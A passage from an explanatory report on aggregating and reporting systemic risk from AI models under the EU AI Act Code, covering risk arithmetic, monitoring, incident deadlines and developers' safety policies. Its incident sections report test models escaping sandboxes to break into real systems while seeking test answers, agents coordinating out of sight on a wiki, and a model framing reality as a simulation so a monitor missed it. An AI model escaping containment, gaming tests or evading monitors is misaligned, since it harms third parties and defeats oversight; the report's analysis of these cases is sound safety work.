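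Counted separately, the two dangers have a combined expected cost of €17 million a year. If they are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 0.002%, so the extra €8 billion of damage when both happen adds only €160,000 to the expected annual cost. If they are linked as tightly as possible, the chance of both is 0.4%, and the extra damage adds €32 million. The link therefore nearly triples the total, although it would have no effect if the two costs were simply added together.

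*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) offers a way to look for such effects. Probabilistic risk assessment comes from nuclear power and aerospace, where analysts trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, then estimate the likelihood and severity of each. In the AI version, assessors start from a model's capabilities, knowledge, access to the world and possible areas of impact. They then examine pairs of these and write a new scenario whenever a combination creates or worsens a risk. They also use a list of ways harm can spread, such as many organisations relying on the same faulty model.

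Assessing factors in pairs can still miss a danger that arises only when three are present together. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a model that combines advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. They suggest drawing such cases from known threats and brainstorming, because checking every possible combination would take too long.

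Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events affect each other's probabilities, can represent many of these links, but they cannot directly represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other. They also become unwieldy when an event has many causes. An event that depends on ten yes-or-no causes can need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, separate probabilities.

### Why scores in a risk matrix cannot be added

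Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that converts likelihood and severity levels into a single score. The Code allows developers to use scores or words instead of probabilities, so a developer can meet the rules for each risk with estimates it cannot add together.

The levels in a risk matrix rank risks, but the distance between levels is usually not constant. A "critical" risk is worse than a "moderate" one, but there is no way to tell how many moderate risks equal a critical one. When levels do have a fixed meaning, each often represents about ten times as much risk as the one below it. Suppose one model has three risks at level 4 and another has a single risk at level 7. Adding the scores gives 12 and 7, so the first model looks worse. But if each level is a factor of ten, the second model's risk is more than 300 times greater.

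Wisakanto and colleagues use six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and nine likelihood levels. The highest likelihood level covers events with odds between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1, and the lowest covers events rarer than 1 in a trillion. A table converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The overall result is the highest risk level any scenario reaches.

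They chose the maximum because averaging can hide the most serious risks, but the maximum can still understate the total risk. Each of M's four dangers has a chance between 0.1% and 1%. If a likelihood band covered that range, the maximum would place M in it, even though the chance of at least one severe harm is 1.39%.

A better approach is to turn the scores back into ranges and add those. Four dangers, each with a probability between 0.1% and 1% a year, give an expected 0.004 to 0.04 severe harms a year. That range is wide, but it shows that the total could be well above the limit for any single danger. The tool that Wisakanto and colleagues built would make this addition fairly easy, because it also lists how many scenarios fall into each combination of severity and likelihood. When they described the tool, it was an early version still in initial user testing.

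Wisakanto and colleagues also object to reducing a whole assessment to one number, because this hides which parts of society would suffer. They group the results under six headings, including failures of critical infrastructure, public health and government. M's developer could report both a total and results grouped this way, which would help the AI Office see whether most of the risk came from one kind of harm.

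### What happened when researchers tried it

According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), researchers often develop scenarios and numerical estimates separately. SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, has tried to combine the two for cyberattacks. In that work, Murray and colleagues calculate the expected yearly damage from each scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

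They first estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI, mostly from historical data. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular test task. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. A computer repeatedly draws one value for each quantity from these ranges and multiplies the values together, which gives a range of possible totals.

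To test one expert reviewer, the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent him. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he is one person in a field with a fair amount of data. The test also shows only that he could spot a wrong input, which is easier than spotting a wrong total.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part worked on a single ransomware scenario, which required about 50 estimates from each of them. For the other scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. The best AI models of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Those 2025 models came before Claude Mythos Preview, so the figures are out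 of date.

The comparison between human and simulated experts is more useful for judging the method. On the ransomware scenario, their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the AI model's estimates were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high. Moderate disagreements can produce such a gap because the method multiplies the quantities. If one group's estimates for attackers, attempts and damage are each half the other's, its total is an eighth as large.

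Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They hope that publishing the estimates will help experts pinpoint where they disagree.

Several of the method's simplifications probably make its totals too low. It gives no weight to attack routes that the researchers left out. It does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. It also probably underestimates risks in which a few extreme events cause most of the damage, which Murray and colleagues think analysts should model separately.

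Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current methods give something like a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the ways in which harm could happen. A lower bound can show that a risk is unacceptable, but not that it is acceptable. This is a serious problem for judging the overall systemic risk, because M's developer has to justify to the AI Office that the risk is acceptable.

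Jackson and colleagues recommend using several risk models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. If the results agree, people can be more confident in them, and if they differ, comparing them shows which assumptions matter. Two risk models might give different estimates of the annual damage but show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, which may be all a developer needs to know. But agreement is weaker evidence when the risk models share inputs. Three risk models that use the same test scores and the same simulated experts could agree and all be wrong. Simulated experts may also have the same blind spots as the AI models whose risks they are estimating.

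### How nuclear safety adds up risk

Nuclear engineers have combined estimates like these for decades. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, which Murray and colleagues have adapted for AI. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a broken pipe, and traces what could happen next, depending on which safety systems work.

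A reactor's risk also depends on what it is doing. At full power, it produces far more heat, but during a shutdown for refuelling, some safety systems may be out of service for maintenance. Analysts estimate how often the reactor's core would suffer damage in each operating state, multiply that rate by the share of the year the plant spends in the state, and add the results:

total rate = Σ (share of the year in the state × rate in that state)

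Suppose a plant runs at full power for 90% of the year, with a rate of 2 in 100,000 per year, and is shut down for the other 10%, with a rate of 10 in 100,000 per year. The total is 1.8 + 1.0 = 2.8 in 100,000 per year. The shutdown takes up a tenth of the year but accounts for more than a third of the risk, which an assessment of full power alone would leave out.

M's developer could apply the same approach to the model's stages. If it opened expert access only for the last three months of the year, the 0.4% chance of a severe harm would fall to about 0.1%. Internal use before release is a little like the reactor's shutdown, since it is short and easy to overlook and may have fewer safeguards.

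The reactor comparison is inaccurate in two ways. A reactor is in one state at a time, so the shares of the year it spends in each state add up to 100%. M's stages overlap because employees keep using it after the public release, so each stage needs its own full share of the year. The risks of a shutdown also end when a reactor starts up again, whereas M's developer has to keep counting a theft of the weights in every later stage.

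Nuclear analysts also have the advantages of failure records for pumps and valves and a single outcome to measure, core damage. Jackson and colleagues note that engineers can specify and limit the ways a reactor fails, while a general-purpose AI model works in open-ended settings where nobody can list every failure. For M, the nearest equivalent to core damage is "at least one severe harm", but this covers events as different as a theft of money and an epidemic.

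Even with these advantages, nuclear analysts cannot assume that backup systems fail independently. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all of the plant's emergency diesel generators. Analysts therefore estimate the chance of such shared failures separately. AI developers could similarly estimate the chance that one new technique would defeat a model's refusals, filters and monitoring together.

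### The objection that totals give false precision

Some critics doubt that combined risk estimates mean much. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems, argued that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, quotes his remark that nuclear power systems had not had "enough time to express themselves", which made any prediction of their risk very uncertain. Carey thinks this also applies to AI. In his view, the AI Act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models will do, and some of the harms it covers, such as threats to democracy, are too diffuse to measure well.

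On this view, a figure such as 1.39% is misleading because it looks accurate to a hundredth of a percentage point, although the estimates behind it could be wrong by a factor of ten. It also suggests that someone has listed all the dangers, when the worst accident may come from a combination that nobody thought of. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that a very detailed risk model can give a false sense of accuracy when there is little data to support it. Insurers can check their flood models against records of past floods, but there are no records of the AI catastrophes that these models are meant to predict.

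Defenders of totals reply that a developer judges the total whether or not it writes one down, because releasing M means accepting all four dangers at once. If the developer never states the total, nobody outside the company can ask whether it forgot about theft or assumed that its tests were independent. A vague prediction, such as that damage will rise "significantly", is also harder to prove wrong, because it could be defended after almost any outcome. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, people know they should review the model.

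Wisakanto and colleagues accept that exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be spurious, so they use broad bands and ask assessors to write down their evidence and assumptions. They argue that even a very rough estimate can matter for a global catastrophe, because a small chance of enormous harm may be reason enough to act.

The reply is a convincing argument for stating a total, but a much weaker one for basing the release decision on it. Suppose M's developer sets an overall limit of 2% for the chance of at least one severe harm. If it assumes a 10% chance that its tests share a flaw that makes them understate risk tenfold, the total is 2.6% and M exceeds the limit. If it assumes a 1% chance, the total is 1.5% and M is within it. The result changes at about 5%, and no available data could show whether the true chance is 3% or 8%, so a company that wanted to release M could choose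 the lower figure.

The developer could make this harder to abuse by reporting the point at which its decision would change. For example, it could say that it would not release M if there were more than a 5% chance that its tests understate M's abilities tenfold. The AI Office could then challenge that claim, for instance by asking how often the developer's earlier tests were that wrong, whereas a bare estimate that the risk is 1.5% would give it little to examine.

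## Monitoring, incident reports and updated assessments

When M's developer released M in month 9, it relied on estimates such as 0.1 hospital attacks a year and a 10% success rate for people trying to misuse M. Once 2 million people are using M, the developer can compare those estimates with what happens. Under the European Commission's Code, the developer must collect this information, revise its assessment when the existing one no longer holds, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

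### What a developer can see after release

Post-market monitoring, under Measure 3.5, runs from a model's release until the developer withdraws it from the market. Its main purpose is to check whether a risk the developer accepted may have become unacceptable. The developer chooses the methods. The Code lists examples, including collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, searching malware and public forums for signs of the model's use, and analysing logs in ways that protect users' privacy. The developer can also read the model's chain of thought, the working text it writes before answering, which is often hidden from customers.

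How much the developer can see depends on where people use M. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the developer published M's weights.

| Where people use M | What the developer can see | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | Requests, answers, chain of thought and use of tools | What users do with the answers |
| Another company's product, through the API | Requests to M and M's answers | The end users, and the other models and tools in the product |
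| Downloaded copies of the weights | Public traces, such as forum posts, malware and research papers | Nearly everything |

Even complete logs can be misread. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the 2026 break-ins, and one that reads the chain of thought would have missed the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. The model repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its reasoning, and the monitor treated that description as correct.

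Outside researchers can find things that the developer's staff overlook. Under Measure 3.5, the developer must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators can work through an API, on the company's premises or hardware, or with downloaded weights. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing them and cannot train models on their tests without permission. It also cannot retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided they follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

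These are strong protections for the researchers who get access. But the Code doesn't define an adequate number of evaluators, and the developer chooses them, so it could admit very few.

### When the developer must revise the Model Report

Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

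- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come true, such as a widely known way around M's filters.
- M's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially or will do so.
- People use M in materially different ways or build it into different products.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved M or a similar model.
- Better test methods have appeared, or new evidence suggests that the earlier assessment was wrong.

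An update can be necessary even if M hasn't changed. Suppose researchers publish a technique in month 11 that triples the length of the hacking tasks that models like M can solve. The developer had allowed for only a doubling from better elicitation. With the new factor, M's result becomes 12 × 3 × 1.5 = 54 hours, above the 40-hour threshold for the upper risk tier. The developer must redo the full assessment and revise the report "within a reasonable amount of time", for which the Code doesn't specify a number of days.

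The timing is stricter when the developer deliberately changes M. The developer must finish the full assessment and the revised report before putting the change on the market. This rule applies only to the market, so employees could get the change earlier.

#### Adding tools in month 12

M's new tools are a deliberate change of this kind. Suppose they double the share of criminal groups that find a usable flaw in hospital software, from 20% to 40%. With the existing safeguards, the expected number of attacks is 20 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2 a year. The developer doubles this to allow for error and gets 0.4, which is above its limit of 0.25, so it strengthens the filters and restricts the tools until only 5% of attempts at misuse succeed. That brings the estimate back to 0.1, or 0.2 after doubling.

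The developer can reuse any results that the tools don't affect, but it must run new hacking evaluations and then test the new safeguards. If each step takes 20 business days, the developer has to start in month 10, only a month after M's release, to launch in month 12.

The developer must send the AI Office the revised report within five business days of approving it. However, the good-faith exception that allows a 15-business-day delay for a first report also applies to updates. Customers could therefore be using the tools while the AI Office has only an interim report.

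#### The six-month update

A company's most capable models on the market need an updated report, based on a new full assessment, at least every six months. M's first report dates from month 9, so the next would be due in month 15. The update in month 12 moves that deadline to month 18. However, the smaller version planned for month 15 will probably require an earlier report because it has weaker filters and many more users.

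The developer can skip the six-month update if M's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if M counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

The exception for unchanged models is the most questionable. Even if M stayed the same, criminals might learn to use it better, or customers might connect it to new software. The developer would still have to update the report if such changes undermined the report's justification, but it would have to notice them first. A fixed review is most useful for finding changes that have gone unnoticed.

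The developer must also review its Framework at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if an incident casts doubt on it. The review covers whether the Framework is good enough and whether the developer has followed it.

### Reporting serious incidents

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Companies that sign the Code accept specific deadlines under Commitment 9.

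| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a developer that never connects an incident to its model never faces a deadline. Suppose attackers use M to shut down a hospital's systems on 1 March. If the developer matches the attack to its logs on 10 March, its report is due by 12 March. If the hospital has already restored its systems, the developer could argue that the disruption was not irreversible and that the report is due by 15 March instead.

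The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. An analysis of the causes can follow, along with any related patterns from monitoring, such as a series of near misses. Until the incident is resolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Resolving an incident means correcting the harm where possible, and assessing and reducing the systemic risk behind it.

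The developer must apply what it learns about the causes of incidents to its risk assessment. It must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research papers, and keep its records for at least five years. Evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time anyone recognises an incident, so the developer needs to keep useful logs before anything goes wrong.

It is less clear which incidents count as serious. The Act's definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights rules. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, which the definition omits, but also states that the Act's definitions prevail. A company could therefore argue that a cybersecurity breach that did little damage was not a serious incident.

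### What one incident should do to an estimate

Suppose one hospital attack involving M succeeds in its first year on the market. The developer had expected 0.1 a year. It would be wrong to keep that figure and also wrong to jump to 1.0 on the strength of a single event. A standard form of Bayes' rule for rare events treats the original estimate as if it came from a certain number of years of records, then adds the new experience:

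new rate = (r × w + n) ÷ (w + t)

Here r is the original rate, w is the number of years of records the estimate is worth, n is the number of new incidents and t is the number of years observed. If the developer thinks its estimate is worth 5 years of records, the new rate is (0.1 × 5 + 1) ÷ (5 + 1) = 0.25 attacks a year. The usual doubling raises that to 0.5, which is twice the limit.

If the developer instead considered its estimate worth 50 years of records, the new rate would be 6 ÷ 51 = 0.118. Doubling that gives 0.235, so M would still pass. The developer should choose w before release, because after an incident it has a strong motive to claim it was very confident all along.

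After a year without a known attack, the rate with w = 5 falls from 0.1 to 0.5 ÷ 6 = 0.083, assuming the developer would hear about every attack. If it hears about only one in ten, a year without a report counts as only a tenth of a year of observation, and the rate falls only to 0.5 ÷ 5.1 = 0.098. A single reported attack would then raise the rate to 1.5 ÷ 5.1 = 0.29, slightly higher than if the developer heard about every attack, because each known attack suggests other, unreported ones.

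Near misses let the developer correct an estimate before anyone is hurt. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Suppose the developer finds 200 attempts to get help with hacking in M's logs, 30 of which succeeded. It had expected 20 successes, or 10%. The 15% success rate raises the estimated number of hospital attacks from 0.1 to 0.15 a year, or 0.3 after doubling, which is above the limit. The true rate could be higher, since the attempts most likely to succeed look most like ordinary work and may never be flagged.

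### When models under test broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the test's answers. The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion the week before OpenAI did, without knowing whose model was responsible.

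The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and within two days found three of the break-ins discussed earlier. The oldest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins. The search missed the January case. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

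Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

#### Harm before release

Post-market monitoring starts too late to catch incidents during pre-release testing. The Code's incident duties apply throughout a model's life, but it does not specifically require developers to monitor test runs as they happen. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but did not run them on the tests in which its models breached Hugging Face. The company later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

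OpenAI also had an earlier warning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent (a model working through a task on its own) exchanging messages on an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that discovery was. They fixed the immediate faults and allowed testing to resume, and the agents broke into Hugging Face days later. Treating the May discovery as a near miss and reassessing the tests might have prevented the break-in.

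A lack of known incidents is weak evidence that none have happened. According to its records, Anthropic knew of no incidents of this kind until 23 July, but at least four had already happened by then.

M's developer could use these findings to estimate its own risk during testing. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs involved a break-in, but four of those hit the same target in the same exercise. Counting those four as one incident leaves three, or about one per 47,000 runs. If M's developer planned 100,000 runs under similar conditions, it would expect about two incidents. This estimate is only a rough starting point because all of Anthropic's cases involved test environments built by the same outside partner, and better isolation should make the rate much lower.

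#### Learning from the causes

A developer's first explanation of an incident can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' alignment, partly because Claude's reasoning referred to its surroundings as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Later reports matter because an initial report filed within five days would probably have contained the mistaken explanation.

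The new explanation also requires different remedies. A developer can fix an operational failure by closing the internet connection, but a reckless model could still cause harm elsewhere. Anthropic therefore added tests for reckless behaviour, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models' rate is still far too high for a developer to rely on their behaviour alone.

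OpenAI found a cause in the test itself. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. It also requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

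#### Which reporting duties applied

The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches seems the most likely to apply. OpenAI identified a link between its models and the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July, so its deadline would have been 29 July at the latest.

Whether the duty applied at all is disputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that an unreleased prototype falls outside Article 55 if the article applies only once a model is on the market. The same disagreement affects internal use. However, OpenAI's case for not reporting would be weak because GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data from Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging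 Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. It would be harder to decide whether the duty covers a break-in by a prototype acting alone.

Two other OpenAI incidents show how unclear the reporting threshold is. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages there, mostly to communicate with each other. Nobody has shown that this caused measurable harm, so there is no obvious deadline for reporting it, according to The Next Web. OpenAI still filed a report. It did not file one for a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

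#### How EU officials found out

Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the Hugging Face case. Gao (2026), in *EU AI Regulation Enters the "Substantive Enforcement" Stage*, reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. But according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before going public. Both accounts could be right if the companies told the AI Office privately and Parliament heard nothing. The official gave no dates, so it is impossible to tell whether either company met the five-day deadline.

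Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that, after these private contacts, the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Office could enforce such requests only from 2 August, by which time both companies had already disclosed their first incidents.

In the wiki case, outside researchers found the agents' activity. OpenAI confirmed it publicly on 5 September, and two days later a Commission spokesperson said officials had received an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission would not say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident promptly or only after the researchers found it.

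## How developers' published assessments cover the stages

Companies send their Model Reports to the AI Office, so outsiders rely mainly on what developers choose to publish. Most leading developers have a standing safety policy that explains what they test for and which results would require stronger safeguards. When they release a major model, they also publish a system card, a long account of its tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all its models together.

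### Three safety policies compared

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. The table compares three of these policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
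| What triggers an assessment | Regular Risk Reports, plus a system card for each new model | A new or changed deployment that might reach a danger threshold | Signs that a model is reaching a set capability level, at any point in its lifecycle |
| Is internal use covered? | Yes, with its own part of the risk argument | Yes, for significant agents used only inside the company | Yes, for large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
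| Unit | All models in Risk Reports, one model in system cards | One model or agent | One model |
| Is each harm judged singly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is a total stated? | Not across kinds of harm | No | No |

The last row matters most for aggregate risk. Under the Code, a company must find the overall systemic risk acceptable, but none of these policies produces a public number or rating for that risk. The companies may give one to the AI Office in confidence.

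In 2024, OpenAI used the worst-case rule to rate its model o1 "medium" overall, because medium was the model's highest score in any category. OpenAI dropped the overall score in the current version of its framework.

Anthropic comes closest to assessing everything together. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, it assessed the catastrophic risk its AI systems pose as a group in several categories, which goes further than the Code explicitly requires. Between Risk Reports, a system card covers each new model. If the model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, Anthropic must discuss how it affects the last Risk Report, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

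Anthropic adopted this system in version 3.0 of its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original version defined capability levels, stated the safeguards each one required, and promised a pause in development and deployment if the company could not put them in place in time. The newer system relies less on fixed thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new version's basic design principle and considers the change a breach of promises that people had relied on.

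Unlike a fixed threshold for one capability, an overall judgement can account for five versions of a model, weak filters and a possible theft. But outsiders can tell when a company has crossed a threshold it set in advance. They will find it much harder to show that a judgement of "low" should have been "moderate".

#### Where the policies meet the EU Code

The three categories of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. The EU's Code also requires signatories to examine harmful manipulation, which OpenAI tracked as "persuasion" until April 2025. OpenAI could therefore follow its framework fully and still leave out a risk that the Code requires it to examine.

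In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's Senate Bill 53. The company describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and the new document as applying the relevant parts of that framework. It adds that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and tests new models against both this framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy.

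A company that keeps two documents can change its voluntary policy without accidentally breaking a legal commitment. However, someone who reads only the voluntary policy, which is better known, may misunderstand what the company owes the AI Office.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 from training to release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The same underlying model is also on sale as Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

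The system card covers most of the stages before release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews it section by section. Anthropic's staff looked for reward hacking during training, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They then watched how the model behaved in pilot use, and ran automated audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. They also tested whether it would publish harmful packages to public software repositories, as Claude Mythos 5 had done. METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also ran their own tests.

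Pilot use by employees deserves more attention than it usually gets. It involves real work, so the model is less likely to identify it as a test, and it happens early enough for the developer to change its plans. However, employees seldom try to misuse the model in the ways criminals would.

#### Decisions near a threshold

Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could help people make known weapons, and a model at CB-2 could help them make new ones. To see how close Mythos 5.2 was to CB-2, Anthropic gave it to teams of experts working on demanding research tasks, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria.

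Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. In the virus task, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

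Mowshowitz agrees with that conclusion but complains that Anthropic has not explained which result would have changed it. "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe," he writes. The complaint is fair, because the estimated time saved nearly doubled between two models released seven weeks apart, and nobody outside the company can tell how close the models are to the upper level.

He disagrees outright with Anthropic's decision on automated AI research. When Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5, it asked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development, and found that it had not. Days before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research.

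If the two measures are comparable, the best estimate was only 5% below the threshold and the range extended well above it, so any reasonable safety margin would have put the model over. The measures may not be quite comparable, since faster research tasks do not always mean faster progress for the company. But safety margins exist for cases like this, and Anthropic's decision would be easier to defend if it had fixed the size of the margin beforehand.

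#### Safeguards at release

The two products share their weights, so the release decision depended heavily on their safeguards. When Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust.

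New filters may block fewer requests because they flag fewer innocent ones or because they miss more dangerous ones. Suppose the old filters blocked 1,000 requests, of which 50 were dangerous, and the new ones block 450. The new filters might still catch all 50 dangerous requests or only 25, and an outsider who sees only the 55% fall in blocks can't tell which. To find out, testers have to try to get dangerous requests past the filters.

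Anthropic took a more cautious approach with Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a wider safety margin against attempts to get around its safeguards, which the company kept temporarily while it worked on reducing false alarms. This is a rare public example of a developer widening a margin at release and intending to narrow it later.

A third way to use the new model, Mythos 5.2, is through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. Pogorelec notes that business customers can use the model this way even if they have not joined the cybersecurity verification programme. The product limits what they can do with the model, but the risk depends on how well those limits hold, so this route needs its own assessment.

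### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as "low". Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research. Anthropic separately assesses the risk that people misuse the model for attacks.

In June, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos 5 "very low", although the executive summary of the system card mistakenly gave the rating as "low" until Anthropic (2026) corrected it on 25 June. After the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in the August Risk Report. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

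Evidence from one stage changed a conclusion reached at an earlier stage, as it should in a repeated assessment. But it took real-world incidents to move the rating by one step. And if a summary can mistakenly change "very low" to "low" without making the document read oddly, readers learn little from those terms.

#### The argument step by step

The assessment of Mythos 5.2 updates the one in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, so most of the reasoning is there. It consists of eight claims:

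1. The models are unlikely to be good at doing harmful things without anyone noticing.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
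6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
8. There is little risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned.

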